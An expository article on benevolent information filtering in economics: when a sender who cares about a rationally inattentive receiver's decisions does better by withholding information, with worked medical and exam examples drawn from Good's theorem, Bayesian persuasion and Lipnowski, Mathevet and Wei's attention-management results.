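# Benevolent Information Filtering for Receivers with Limited Attention

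## Why free information cannot hurt, and what changes when it costs effort

Benevolent information filtering is the practice of withholding, merging or shortening information for the benefit of the person who will use it. A doctor filters when he hands a patient one page instead of the whole file, and an analyst does so when she writes an executive summary for a minister. Economists model the practice with a sender, who chooses what information to make available, and a receiver, who processes it and makes a decision. The sender wants only that the receiver decide well. By a classic theorem of decision theory, additional information cannot leave the receiver worse off on average if it takes no effort to absorb. But most reading does take effort, so even a sender with the receiver's interests at heart may have reason to hold something back.

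### A patient and two treatments

Suppose a patient must choose between treatments A and B, and exactly one of them will work for her. She does not know which one, and economists call this unknown fact the state. Her payoff is 100 if she picks the right treatment and 0 if she picks the wrong one. Before reading anything, she gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4, which is her prior belief. Her doctor has the test results and will write her a summary. After reading it, she revises her probabilities by Bayes's rule, and the result is her posterior belief.

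An information policy is a rule, fixed in advance, for which message the sender sends in each state. Under full disclosure, the doctor writes "A" whenever A is right and "B" whenever B is right. If he writes the same thing in both states, he is pooling them, and the patient learns nothing. Many policies lie in between. Suppose the summary names the right treatment 80% of the time, whichever treatment that is. A patient who reads "A" then believes A is right with probability 0.86, and one who reads "B" believes A is right with probability 0.27. The message is "A" 56% of the time and "B" 44% of the time, so her posterior beliefs average 0.6, which is the prior. The average equals the prior under every policy, so Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2022), in *Optimal Attention Management*, treat an information policy as a distribution of posterior beliefs with that average.

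The 80% summary is a garbling of full disclosure, meaning a less informative version of it, made by swapping the true message one time in five. A doctor can garble information by writing vaguely, and a patient can garble it by reading carelessly. The mathematics is the same. Lipnowski and colleagues model inattention as garbling by the receiver. She may choose any garbling of what the sender provides, so the sender's policy limits how much she can learn but doesn't guarantee that she learns anything.

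### The free-information theorem

With no summary, the patient takes A and expects 60. Under full disclosure she always chooses correctly and expects 100, so perfect information is worth 40 to her. The 80% summary raises her expected payoff to 80, so it is worth 20. A summary that is right only 55% of the time is worth nothing, because even after reading "B" she still thinks A is slightly more likely to be right and takes it. No policy can reduce her expected payoff below 60.

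In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short general proof that a person who maximises expected payoff expects to do at least as well if she looks at the evidence before choosing. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer: if a probability based on little evidence and one based on much evidence are both correct relative to their evidence, why act on the one based on more? The proof compares two ways of adding up the same numbers. For the 80% summary, the numbers are as follows, where each entry is the payoff of 100 multiplied by the probability that the message arrives and the treatment is right.

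| | Take A | Take B | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary reads "A" | 48 | 8 | 48 |
| Summary reads "B" | 12 | 32 | 32 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 80 |

A patient without the summary has to pick the same column in every row, so she gets at most 60, whereas with the summary she can pick the better entry in each row. The sum of the row maxima is always at least the largest column total, and it is larger unless a single treatment is best in every row.

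Frank Ramsey proved a similar result before Good did, in a note that remained unpublished until the philosopher Brian Skyrms found it in 1986. Torsell traces a related argument to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell extended the idea from comparing some information with none to comparing different sources. If one policy is a garbling of another, every receiver who updates correctly does at least as well with the ungarbled one, whatever decision she faces. Economists usually mean this ordering when they call one policy "more informative" than another.

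The theorem assumes that the receiver updates correctly and that learning does not itself change how well the treatments work. It would not cover a patient whose fear on reading the summary slowed her recovery. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a short online essay, calls Good's conclusion clearly false in its unqualified form and examines what the proof presupposes. The usual Bayesian reply, which Wheeler records as part of the lore of the field, is that the supposed exceptions all involve a hidden cost of learning, and that once this cost is counted, the problem is an ordinary trade-off. Ayer had asked about evidence a person already has, whereas Good's proof concerns evidence she could go and get. Good answered that consulting one's own records is also an observation, and worth making "provided that the cost is negligible." The doctor's summary, which the patient has at home but has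 not read, is such a record.

### When reading takes effort

Now suppose the full summary takes effort to work through, and that this effort reduces the patient's payoff by 50. If she reads it, she chooses correctly and gets 100, minus 50 for the effort, which leaves 50. If she doesn't read it, she takes A and expects 60. She therefore leaves it unread, which is rational because the information would raise her expected payoff by only 40, less than the 50 she would lose to the effort.

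The patient's welfare can now be measured in two ways that give different answers. Her material payoff is the value of her decision before subtracting effort, which is 100 if she reads and 60 if she does not. Her net payoff is the material payoff minus the attention cost, which is 50 if she reads and 60 if she does not. She maximises her net payoff, so she does not read. A doctor who cares only about her health wants to maximise her material payoff and wishes she would read. If he could force her to, she would make better decisions but have a lower net payoff. Lipnowski and colleagues deliberately build this difference into their model. Their sender wants the receiver to make good decisions, as a teacher wants a student to get good exam results, and does not count the receiver's effort as a loss.

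A real patient can also skim. The theory of rational inattention, which the macroeconomist Christopher Sims introduced in papers from 1998 and 2003, treats skimming as the normal case. *Behavioral Inattention* (Gabaix 2017), a survey of the field, describes traditional economics as assuming that people process all the information freely available to them. Sims's receiver instead chooses how much to learn and about what, weighing the benefit for her decision against the effort of attention. To work out her choice, we need to specify how much effort each possible degree of attention takes, and the literature mostly uses two such specifications.

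One is the expected reduction in entropy, the measure of uncertainty that Claude Shannon devised for information theory. Entropy is zero for a person who is certain and, with two states, reaches its maximum of one bit at even odds. The patient's 60/40 prior has an entropy of 0.97 bits. Full disclosure removes all of it, and the 80% summary removes 0.27 bits on average. The effort of paying attention is then proportional to the expected number of bits removed. *Persuasion with Rational Inattention* (Bloedel and Segal, 2019) models the receiver's effort this way. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) also use a cost proportional to the reduction in uncertainty, but for producing information rather than receiving it.

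The other measure is the squared distance between the prior and posterior beliefs, averaged over the messages and multiplied by a cost parameter κ. Lipnowski and colleagues use it chiefly because it makes the mathematics tractable. For the patient, full disclosure moves her belief from (0.6, 0.4) to either (1, 0) or (0, 1). The squared distances are 0.32 and 0.72, and their average, weighted by 0.6 and 0.4, is 0.48. Setting κ to about 104 gives a complete reading an attention cost of 50, as before.

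When reading takes that much effort, the patient does best by skimming the summary until she is 74% sure which treatment is better and then choosing it, rather than by reading everything or ignoring the summary.

| | Material payoff | Attention cost | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not read | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Skims | 74 | about 10 | about 64 |
| Reads everything | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The doctor would rank these rows by the first column and the patient by the last. Under the squared-distance measure, the patient reads everything if a complete reading costs no more than 24, skims if it costs between 24 and 120, and ignores the summary if it costs 120 or more. The entropy measure gives a similar picture, except that the effort needed for each further step keeps rising as she nears certainty. A receiver with entropy costs therefore never becomes completely sure, however low the cost of attention,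 and always makes some mistakes, which matters for later results. If a full reading cost 50 on that measure, the patient would stop when she was about 79% sure.

The two models also differ in what the receiver is trying to learn. In Lipnowski and colleagues' model, the receiver spends effort learning the state from the available data, as when a patient works through test results. In Bloedel and Segal's, the receiver spends effort working out which message the sender sent, so any needless variation in the messages adds to the receiver's work.

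Inattention is real and measurable, but it is more doubtful whether people choose their attention well. Gabaix collects studies of how far buyers respond to price components that are easy to overlook, on a scale from 0 (they ignore the component) to 1 (they take full account of it). The average estimate is 0.44, and attention is higher where more is at stake, as the theory predicts. *Is Attention Produced Optimally?* (Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments that varied the reward for accuracy and elicited what participants would pay to make the task easier. Willingness to pay rose with the reward, but by less than it would have if participants had known how much effort attention took them, and experience and feedback did not necessarily correct the error. Attention is also hard to measure because, as Caplin (2016) notes in the review *Measuring and Modeling Attention*,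 ordinary choice data mix up what people want with what they perceive. Someone who sees the patient take A cannot tell whether she read the summary and agreed with it or never opened it. Her material payoff can in principle be observed once the treatment has worked or failed, but her net payoff also depends on effort that nobody else sees and that she may misjudge herself.

### Choosing the policy in advance

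The filtering models also need a way to describe a sender who designs information strategically. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) provides one, using the example of a sender who is not benevolent. A prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the facts. A judge values a just verdict at 1 and an unjust one at 0, and both begin with a probability of guilt of 0.3. Without evidence the judge acquits, and under full disclosure she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that produces an incriminating report on every guilty defendant and on three in seven of the innocent. Half of the defendants with incriminating reports are then guilty, so the judge's posterior after such a report is 0.5 and she is just willing to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty. As Kamenica and Gentzkow point out, Bayes's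 rule requires her posterior beliefs to average to the prior but puts no other constraint on their distribution.

The free-information theorem holds even here. The judge reaches the just verdict in 70% of cases, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence, so the prosecutor's evidence neither helps nor hurts her.

All this requires the prosecutor to commit to the policy before he learns the facts, and the judge to know the policy. If the prosecutor could choose the report after learning the facts, he would always produce an incriminating one, and the judge would start to ignore it. Kamenica (2019), in a review of the literature, says this extra power to commit distinguishes Bayesian persuasion from other models of communication. According to the review, the same outcomes arise if the sender publicly chooses how much to learn privately and then decides how much of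 it to reveal in verifiable messages.

Models of benevolent filtering keep the committed sender but make his payoff equal to the receiver's material payoff. If attention were free, such a sender could do no better than disclose everything.

### Simon's call for filters

The idea that a well-designed system should hold information back is older than any of these models in which attention takes effort. Herbert Simon presented it in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971). Using his neighbours' rabbits as an example, he said that a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce, and that in the same way "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (reproduced in Conversable Economist, *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). He argued that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient, and suggested that his friends work out what the *New York Times*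 cost them with their reading time included.

Organisations tended to overlook the attention that reading takes. Simon gave the example of a foreign office whose teletypes fell behind with incoming dispatches at busy times. The office bought faster printers, but apparently no one asked whether the minister and his staff could read the extra paper. In Simon's view, an information system conserves attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out. *Information and Attention* quotes a passage in which he says the crucial question about a system is "how much information it will allow to be withheld" from everyone else, although designers usually begin with what it will supply.

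*Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) reports that the discussants emphasised different concerns. Martin Shubik, an economist at Yale, agreed that the best system need not process the most data. He said that detailed accounts do not protect the average stockholder, because a swindler can cheat him with footnotes he does not understand. Karl Deutsch, a political scientist at Harvard, worried about what a filter discards. Abstractions can lose their meaning without the history behind them, and he wanted some redundancy in an organisation so that a single bottleneck could not eliminate relevant information.

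Simon's filter saves the manager time, but his talk did not settle whether it also improves her decisions, given that she was always free to skip whatever she did not care to read. Half a century later, *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) proved that withholding information can improve the decisions of a rationally inattentive receiver when more than one issue is at stake.

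## When withholding improves decisions, and when it cannot

The 2020 proof relies on a game in which the sender moves first but the receiver decides how much she learns. For example, a doctor can shorten a summary but cannot make his patient read it. Whether withholding helps therefore depends on how the receiver uses her attention once some of the information is withheld.

### The model

Lipnowski and colleagues restate the game in their 2022 paper. The sender chooses an information policy. The receiver learns the policy before she sees the message, and decides how closely to read by choosing a garbling of the policy, a noisier version of it. She then sees the garbled message, updates her beliefs and acts.

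M(q) is the expected material payoff when the receiver's posterior beliefs follow the distribution q, and C(q) is the attention cost of arriving at that distribution. If the sender offers policy p, the receiver picks the q that maximises M(q) − C(q) among all garblings of p. The sender foresees this and picks the p that leads to the highest M(q). If several garblings are equally good for the receiver, Lipnowski and colleagues assume that she chooses the one the sender prefers.

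The policy p appears in neither player's payoff. It only limits which q the receiver may choose, so Lipnowski and colleagues describe the sender's problem as one of delegation, in which he sets the options and she chooses among them. Full disclosure makes every option available, and withholding removes some. Withholding helps him only if it removes the option she would have chosen and he prefers the one she chooses instead.

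The doctor can also limit his search to policies that the patient will read in full. If she would blur policy p into policy q, he could offer q from the start. She would read all of q, because every way of blurring it was already available to her under p. The 2022 paper adds that at least one best policy needs no more messages than there are states. With two treatments, the doctor never needs more than two messages.

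### The theorem

Lipnowski and colleagues write that full information is "universally optimal if and only if the environment comprises one issue." One issue means two states, such as "A is right" and "B is right". Full disclosure is then optimal for every decision the receiver might face and every attention cost the model allows. With three or more states, the sender does strictly better by withholding something under at least one combination of decision and cost.

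Under the second half of the theorem, a third state makes useful withholding possible but does not guarantee it. In the three-state case that Lipnowski and colleagues later solved, full disclosure remains best as long as attention takes little effort. Since almost any real decision involves more than two possible states, the theorem rarely rules out withholding in practice. It also does not quantify how much withholding could help.

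Bloedel and Segal found the same distinction in their model, in which the receiver must exert effort to decipher messages. With two states and a sender who shares the receiver's material payoff, full disclosure is always optimal. With three or more states, they give examples in which full disclosure is strictly worse than coarser disclosure, even though the receiver has only two actions.

### Why two states leave nothing to gain

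With two states, a belief is a single number, the probability that A is right. When the patient whose cost of a complete reading is 50 receives the full results, her belief moves from 0.6 to either 0.26 or 0.74, and her material payoff is 74.

Suppose the doctor tries to make her surer by blurring the bad news about A. He writes "certainly A" in five out of nine cases where A is right, and "unclear" in all other cases. When he writes "unclear", the probability that A is right is 0.4, so her belief in A can no longer fall to 0.26, however closely she reads. She could still become certain of A, but she now stops at 0.71, short of the 0.74 she reached before, and her material payoff falls to 67.

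The same thing happens with any two-state decision. Suppose a curve shows her payoff at each belief, minus the cost of reaching that belief. If reading takes her to one of two beliefs, her expected net payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining those two points on the curve. Under full disclosure she picks the pair with the highest line, and no part of the curve rises above that line. If the doctor then puts her lower belief out of reach, her new lower belief must be nearer the prior, at a point on or below the old line. The line from that point to her old upper belief is at least as steep as the old line. Beyond the old upper belief, the curve never rises above the old line, so moving to a higher belief cannot make the new line steeper. She therefore stops at her old upper belief or before it.

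Whatever the doctor withholds, the patient's beliefs therefore end up between the two she could have reached under full disclosure. Any such distribution of beliefs is a garbling of the one she would have chosen under full disclosure, so by Blackwell's result it cannot support better decisions. Nor will blurring a summary get her to pay attention to it if she would ignore the full version.

### What a third state changes

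With three states, the receiver chooses both how much to learn and which distinctions to learn. Lipnowski and colleagues attribute the sender's opportunity to improve her decisions to the second choice, because withholding information limits which distinctions she can blur. Bloedel and Segal compare this choice to multi-tasking, since attention to one aspect competes with attention to another.

A small extension of the patient's problem illustrates this. Suppose she has one of three conditions. The first, with probability 0.6, calls for treatment A. The other two, one common (0.3) and one rare (0.1), both call for B. The payoffs are as before, and her attention cost follows the squared-distance measure with κ = 60. The doctor can write a summary that names the condition or one that names only the right treatment.

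| The summary names | Material payoff | Attention cost | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The condition | 97.0 | 20.2 | 76.8 |
| Only the treatment | 100 | 23.4 | 76.6 |

If the summary names the condition, she reads closely enough never to miss the rare one and never to take B when A is right. But about one time in ten, she mistakes the common B condition for the condition that calls for A. These mistakes lower her expected payoff by 3.0 and save her 3.2 in effort, so from her point of view they are worth making.

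If the summary names only the treatment, she can't be careless about the common condition alone. Any blurring now mixes A with both B conditions, which saves less effort per mistake and is no longer worthwhile, so she reads everything and always chooses correctly. The doctor gains 3 points by leaving out the diagnosis, and the patient loses about 0.2. If the attention cost κ were below about 53, she would choose correctly under either summary, and the doctor would gain nothing by leaving out the diagnosis.

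Whether withholding helps also depends on how the model measures effort. Once the patient knows that she should take treatment B, the diagnosis makes no difference to her decision. Whether she ignores it depends on whether she can discard decision-irrelevant aspects of the state at no attention cost. *Inattentive Economies* (Angeletos and Sastry, 2019) uses this property of attention costs to study when markets with inattentive people are efficient. Entropy costs have the property, so a patient with those costs would treat the two B conditions alike, and leaving out the diagnosis would change nothing. Squared-distance costs lack it, so in this example an irrelevant detail affects where she makes her mistakes. In this model, a sender can change the behaviour of a receiver with entropy costs only by withholding something that matters to the decision.

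### A fixed capacity gives no reason to withhold

In these models, a reader's limited capacity does not by itself justify withholding information, though people often defend filtering on that ground. Bloedel and Segal consider a receiver with a pure capacity limit, who can process up to a fixed number of bits without effort and nothing beyond that. Full disclosure is always optimal for her, however many states there are.

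This is because such a receiver has no effort to save below her limit, so she wants exactly what the sender wants, the highest material payoff. She can also learn from the full policy anything she could learn from a restricted one by discarding the rest herself, which uses no more of her capacity. Suppose the patient can absorb 0.27 bits, just enough for the summary that is right 80% of the time. Given the complete results, she can reduce them to that summary herself. She can even reach 81% by making fewer mistakes when A is right and more when B is right.

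So withholding can help only if the patient herself chooses how much attention to pay. A patient who stops reading because she has read all she can loses nothing when the doctor gives her more, but one who stops because reading on isn't worth the effort may continue, or read differently, if he gives her less. Simon's foreign office could have been in either position. If the minister's staff read as much as they could and always picked out the most useful dispatches, faster printers would have done no harm in this model. That conclusion would change if sorting the dispatches took attention.

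### If the sender counts the effort, he should disclose everything

If the sender instead cares about the receiver's net payoff, and so gives her effort the same weight she does, full disclosure is again optimal. The argument does not depend on a particular formula for attention costs.

Let V(p) be the highest net payoff the receiver can reach when the sender offers policy p. Suppose p′ is a garbling of p. The receiver can make any blurred version of p′ from p by first blurring p into p′ and then blurring further. Her choices under p therefore include all her choices under p′, at the same cost, so V(p) is at least as large as V(p′). Every policy is a garbling of full disclosure, so full disclosure maximizes V.

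This is the free-information theorem with the effort of reading included. It requires only that ignoring information leaves the receiver no worse off. For example, a patient who decides the summary isn't worth reading loses nothing by having it.

Even when withholding improves the receiver's decisions, it cannot make her better off by her own reckoning, because her net payoff in this model is highest under full disclosure. Any improvement comes from effort she would not have chosen to spend if everything had been available. Such withholding is paternalistic, and Lipnowski and colleagues list "paternalistic information design" among their paper's keywords.

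A sender may prefer to withhold information even if he gives some weight to the receiver's effort. In the example with three conditions, naming only the treatment raises the patient's material payoff by 3.0 and her effort by 3.2. A doctor would therefore prefer this shorter summary if he gave her effort less than about 94% of its full weight, and above that he would name the condition. This threshold will differ in other cases, but it will never exceed full weight.

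### Effort alone is not enough

Even if the receiver chooses her effort and the sender discounts it, withholding may not improve her decision if she cannot choose what to learn. *Persuading an Inattentive and Privately Informed Receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2025) models attention as the probability that the receiver updates her beliefs. She either takes in the message or misses it, and effort makes taking it in more likely. The paper's sender wants her to take a particular action. Suppose instead that he is benevolent, and that a message improves her decision by W if she takes it in, which happens with probability e. The expected improvement is e × W. A more informative message has a higher W, which makes effort more worthwhile, so she also chooses a higher e. Both factors rise with the information he provides, so he should disclose everything, however many states there are.

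In the Lipnowski model, withholding information can improve decisions only if the receiver chooses how much effort to make and has several distinctions to choose among, and the sender gives her effort less weight than she does.

In the Lipnowski model, withholding can help only when there are several distinctions to learn, because the effort of learning depends on where the receiver's beliefs end up, whichever document she reads. Suppose instead that each document takes a fixed amount of effort, and that the patient has two reports about the same two treatments. A short one is right 80% of the time and takes 5 units of effort, and a long one is always right and takes 30. Her net payoff is 75 with the short report and 70 with the long one, so she reads the short one. If the doctor withholds it, she reads the long one, since 70 still beats the 60 she gets from reading nothing, and her material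 payoff rises from 80 to 100. Withholding therefore helps here with only two states, which it could not do in the Lipnowski model, because there she could skim the long report to 80% accuracy for the same 5 units of effort.

Lipnowski and colleagues point to a version of this problem in court, analyzed by Lester, Persico and Visschers. A judge decides which evidence to admit, and the jury then chooses which of it to examine, which takes effort. In some of their examples, excluding evidence reduces sentencing errors. The condition about effort still holds in the patient's version, where she ends up 5 units worse off by her own measure and a doctor who fully counted her effort would make both reports available.

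### Do people adjust their attention this way?

All of this assumes that the receiver adjusts her attention to the stakes and to what the sender has done. The evidence is better for adjustment to the stakes. Dean and Neligh (2017), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, varied the incentives in laboratory tasks and found that participants changed how much attention they paid, broadly as the theory predicts. Models with fixed attention did not fit the results, and neither did the entropy-based costs that applied work often assumes. The data fitted better with a wider class, posterior-separable costs, in which the cost is an average over the posterior beliefs a person might reach. The squared-distance measure also belongs to that class, but this does not show that people follow it in particular.

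Adjusting to another person is harder. Spurlino (2026), in *Rationally inattentive and strategically (Un)sophisticated*, ran an online game in which two players each decided whether to accept a deal. A red deal gave the red player 90 points and the blue player 10, and a blue deal did the reverse. If either player refused, both got 30. A player's points were their percentage chance of winning a ten-dollar bonus. To find out the deal's colour, each player had to judge whether a grid held more red or more blue dots. The easy grid had 100 dots, with 8 more of one colour than the other, and the hard grid had 225, with 5 more. Participants judging grids on their own were right 84% of the time on the easy grid and 61% on the hard one.

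A player's decision to accept a deal should depend on the opponent's grid as well as the player's own. An opponent with an easy grid will mostly accept deals that favour him and refuse the rest, so accepting becomes less attractive to the player. Each of the 100 participants played 120 rounds without feedback, covering all four combinations of their own and their opponent's grid difficulty, and always knew which grid the opponent had.

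Participants responded strongly to their own grid. They accepted favourable deals about 50 percentage points more often than unfavourable ones when their grid was easy, compared with 15 points when it was hard. The opponent's grid had almost no effect. When the opponent had the easy grid, participants accepted unfavourable deals about 3 points less often, which was significant only at the 10% level. In a statistical grouping, 95 of the 100 participants fell into a cluster whose average response to the opponent's grid was between 0 and 2 points.

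Spurlino attributes this to mistaken beliefs about what the other player knew. Participants thought that opponents with the easy grid accepted their own favourable deals about 26 points more often than unfavourable ones, when the true difference was about 50. In a follow-up, participants played against a computer that copied the average behaviour of the earlier human players, and they were told its fixed strategy. This time they did adjust, concentrating on spotting and refusing unfavourable deals when the computer imitated a player with the easy grid.

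The receiver in the filtering models is more like the participants in the follow-up. She knows the sender's policy, as they knew the computer's, and only has to respond to it. The sender is more like the participants in the main experiment, because he has to predict how another person will allocate her attention, which they did badly. Those participants were members of the public who got no feedback. A doctor who sees the results of his summaries may learn to predict better, but the models assume that he predicts perfectly.

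Other experiments suggest that receivers can cope when only one party has to work for information. In a buyer-seller game that Spurlino discusses, the seller knew a product's quality but buyers had to make an effort to learn it, and the buyers adjusted well to the seller's motives for deceiving them. In an experiment by de Clippel and Rozen, the sender could obscure the information, and receivers again responded well to his incentives. But in an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, senders could choose how complicated to make a disclosure, and they chose complicated ones more often than theory predicts. This benefited the senders, probably because receivers inferred too little from a sender's choice to make his message hard to read.

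None of these senders was withholding information for the receiver's benefit. None of the works that the economics index IDEAS lists as citing Lipnowski and colleagues is plainly a laboratory test of attention management, and no direct test has turned up elsewhere. One would be easy enough to design. Participants would face the same decision with the same payoffs, and the experimenter would vary only whether a particular detail was available. The theory predicts that removing the detail leads to more correct choices and more time spent reading in some tasks with three or more states, but never to more correct choices in tasks with two states. To test the welfare claim, the experimenter could also ask participants which version they would rather work with. If the theory is right, they should never prefer the version without the detail, even when it leads them to better decisions.

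## How much to withhold: a three-state case worked out

In 2020, Lipnowski and colleagues proved when withholding can help, but their theorem doesn't determine what a sender should withhold. They addressed that question in 2022, using a model simple enough to solve for any prior and any cost of attention.

Lipnowski and colleagues use the example of a teacher who prepares a student for an exam that someone else sets. The answer to each question is true, uncertain or false, coded as 1, 0 and −1. The student can explain her response, so she may give any number between −1 and 1, where 0.5 means something like "probably true". She loses the squared distance between her answer and the right one. If the right answer is 1, she loses 1 by answering 0 and 0.25 by answering 0.5. The effort of attention also lowers her payoff, by κ times the squared distance between her prior and posterior beliefs,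 as it did for the patient. The teacher decides how the lesson presents each question. He cares about her exam result but not her effort.

Suppose the three answers are equally common. The student's best response is the average of the three codes, weighted by her beliefs. If she thinks a question is true with probability 2/3 and uncertain with probability 1/3, she answers 2/3. Without a lesson she answers 0 every time, which is wrong by 1 on two questions out of three, so her expected loss is 0.667. With any lesson, her expected loss is 0.667 minus the average of her squared answers. The teacher therefore prefers, among the lessons she would read in full, the one that spreads her answers most widely around 0.

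### The test for full attention

As with the doctor, the teacher can limit his search to lessons that the student will read in full. To find them, Lipnowski and colleagues compare two distances between any pair of messages. One is the choice distance, meaning how much the student's answer changes between one message and the other. The other is the psychological distance, which is √κ times the distance between the two beliefs. She keeps the two messages apart if

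change in answer ≥ √κ × change in belief,

and otherwise she prefers to merge them.

Under full disclosure, the receiver's answer changes by 1 between the messages "true" and "uncertain". Her belief moves from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0), where the entries are the probabilities of true, uncertain and false, and the distance between those points is √2, or about 1.414. She keeps the two messages apart only if 1 is at least √2 × √κ, so κ can be at most 0.5. The beliefs behind "true" and "false" are equally far apart, but her answer changes by 2, so she keeps those messages apart as long as κ is at most 2.

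The comparison works because the benefit and the cost of attention are both quadratic, so the student's net payoff curves the same way everywhere along the straight line between two beliefs. If it curves upwards, each step towards certainty is worth more than the last, and she distinguishes the messages fully. If it curves downwards, she prefers not to distinguish them at all. She never stops partway between two messages. The patient's payoff had a different shape, which is why she could stop at 74% certainty.

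When a lesson has three messages, the student can be careless in many more ways. She might occasionally mix up the first and third messages, or mix up all three at different rates. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that the teacher only has to test neighbouring pairs, with the messages ordered by the answers they lead to. If every pair passes, the student reads everything. If any form of carelessness benefits her, so does completely merging some pair of neighbours. The result excludes redundant messages, whose beliefs are averages of the beliefs behind other messages. Testing neighbours is enough because changes in the answer add up along the order, while changes in belief can partly cancel. If the student had to give several numbers at once, her answers would have no single order, and the teacher would have to test every pair.

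With two states, vaguer messages would shrink both distances in the same proportion and leave the result of the test unchanged. With three, the teacher can also change the direction in which a message moves her beliefs. Write Δa for the change in her answer between two neighbouring messages and Δz for the change in the probability she gives to "uncertain". The squared distance between the beliefs is then ½(Δa)² + 1½(Δz)², and the test becomes

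|Δz / Δa| ≤ s\*, where s\* = √((2 − κ) / 3κ).

Learning about z takes the receiver effort and does not by itself change her answer, so a message is less worth reading the more it moves z relative to a. The cutoff s\* is 1 when κ is 0.5 and falls to 0 when κ reaches 2.

### What the student learns from full disclosure

For each exam question, the student can ask whether it leans true or false and whether it has a definite answer at all. The first is worth her attention up to κ = 2, and the second only up to κ = 0.5.

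For any κ between those values, the formulas imply that she attends to the first issue and ignores the second. She never takes a true statement for a false one, but she doesn't try to recognise the uncertain ones, so she puts half of them with the true statements and half with the false. A statement she has grouped with the true ones is then true with probability 2/3 and uncertain with probability 1/3. She answers 2/3 for statements in that group and −2/3 for those in the other, and her expected loss is 0.667 − 0.444 = 0.222. In their appendix, Lipnowski and colleagues call the policy with these two beliefs the orthogonal policy, because it changes her answer without changing z.

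Her loss under full disclosure therefore jumps from 0 to 0.222 as κ passes 0.5, and stays there until κ reaches 2. In that range she drops a whole issue, so the teacher may be able to do better than full disclosure.

### The five regimes

Two kinds of distortion are enough. The teacher downplays if he sometimes presents a true or false statement as uncertain and is otherwise accurate. He exaggerates if he presents every uncertain statement as either true or false and is accurate about the rest. In separating exaggeration, he presents all the uncertain statements the same way, for example as false, so that "true" remains completely reliable. In partial exaggeration, he presents some as true and some as false, in unequal proportions.

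The thresholds between these policies depend on the prior only through r, the prior probability of "uncertain" divided by 1 minus the absolute difference between the prior probabilities of "true" and "false". With equal priors, r is 1/3. The table gives the thresholds in terms of r. The losses are calculated from the paper's formulas for equal priors.

| Best policy | Range of κ | With equal priors | Expected loss | Loss if he disclosed everything |
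|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | up to 1/2 | up to 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Downplaying | from 1/2 to 2 / (1 + ¾(1 + r)²) | 0.5 to 6/7 (0.857) | rises from 0 to 0.167 | 0.222 |
| Separating exaggeration | from there to 2 / (1 + 3r²) | 6/7 to 1.5 | 0.167 | 0.222 |
| Partial exaggeration | from there to 2 | 1.5 to 2 | rises from 0.167 to 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Silence | above 2 | above 2 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

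In the last row, the teacher's silence makes no difference, because the student ignores whatever the teacher provides when κ > 2. The teacher might as well disclose everything.

Withholding helps the student most when the attention cost κ is just above 0.5, slightly too high for her to read everything. Hiding a tiny share of the answers then prevents almost all of the loss of 0.222. The gain is 0.056 in the range of separating exaggeration and falls to zero at κ = 2, where the best policy tells her exactly what she would have learned from full disclosure. In this model, the most inattentive reader gains the least from filtering, though a sender might expect her to need it most.

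The first and last thresholds are the same for every prior, but the middle two vary considerably. If a tenth of the questions are uncertain and the rest are split equally between true and false, r is 0.1. Downplaying is best up to κ = 1.05, and separating exaggeration is best from there to 1.94. If four fifths are uncertain, r is 0.8 and these thresholds fall to 0.58 and 0.68, so partial exaggeration takes up most of the range. The prior also determines which statements are merged under separating exaggeration. If true statements are more common than false ones, the teacher merges the uncertain statements with the false ones, which keeps the more common message exact.

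### The case κ = 0.75

With equal priors and κ = 0.75, the teacher should downplay. Everything that follows is a calculation from the paper's formulas.

Under full disclosure, the student answers ±2/3 and loses 0.222 on the exam. Her belief moves from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/3, 1/3, 0) or its mirror image. The squared distance is 1/9 + 0 + 1/9 = 0.222, and multiplying it by 0.75 gives an attention cost of 0.167. Her net payoff is −0.222 − 0.167 = −0.389. If she read everything, she would lose nothing on the exam, but the squared distance would be 0.667 and the attention cost 0.5. Her net payoff would be −0.5, so she does better by skimming.

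To find the best policy, start with the cutoff:

s\* = √((2 − 0.75) / (3 × 0.75)) = √0.556 = 0.745.

After the message "true", the student answers 1 and assigns no probability to the uncertain state. By symmetry, the student answers 0 after the message "uncertain". Because the two answers differ by 1, the probability that a question labelled "uncertain" really is uncertain can be at most 0.745. Above that, the student would no longer read in full. The teacher chooses 0.745 to withhold as little as possible.

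Let π be the share of true statements, and also of false ones, that he presents as uncertain. True and false statements together are twice as common as uncertain ones, so a statement he presents as uncertain really is uncertain with probability 1/(1 + 2π). Setting this equal to 0.745 gives π = 0.171, or 17.1% of each type.

The original test confirms the result. The message "uncertain" produces the belief (0.127, 0.745, 0.127), and "true" produces (1, 0, 0). The squared distance between them is 0.762 + 0.556 + 0.016 = 1.333, and multiplying by 0.75 gives a psychological distance of 1. This equals the change in her answer, so she is only just willing to read everything.

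Her loss now comes entirely from the statements the teacher has downplayed. They make up 0.171 × 2/3 = 0.114 of the exam, and on each she answers 0 and loses 1. Her expected loss is therefore 0.114, about half of what it was.

She reads "true" or "false" on 55.3% of the questions, and each time her belief moves a squared distance of 0.667. On the other 44.7% she reads "uncertain", and her belief moves a squared distance of 0.255. The average is 0.482, so her attention cost is 0.75 × 0.482 = 0.362. Her effort has more than doubled, and her net payoff is −0.114 − 0.362 = −0.476, which is 0.087 lower than under full disclosure.

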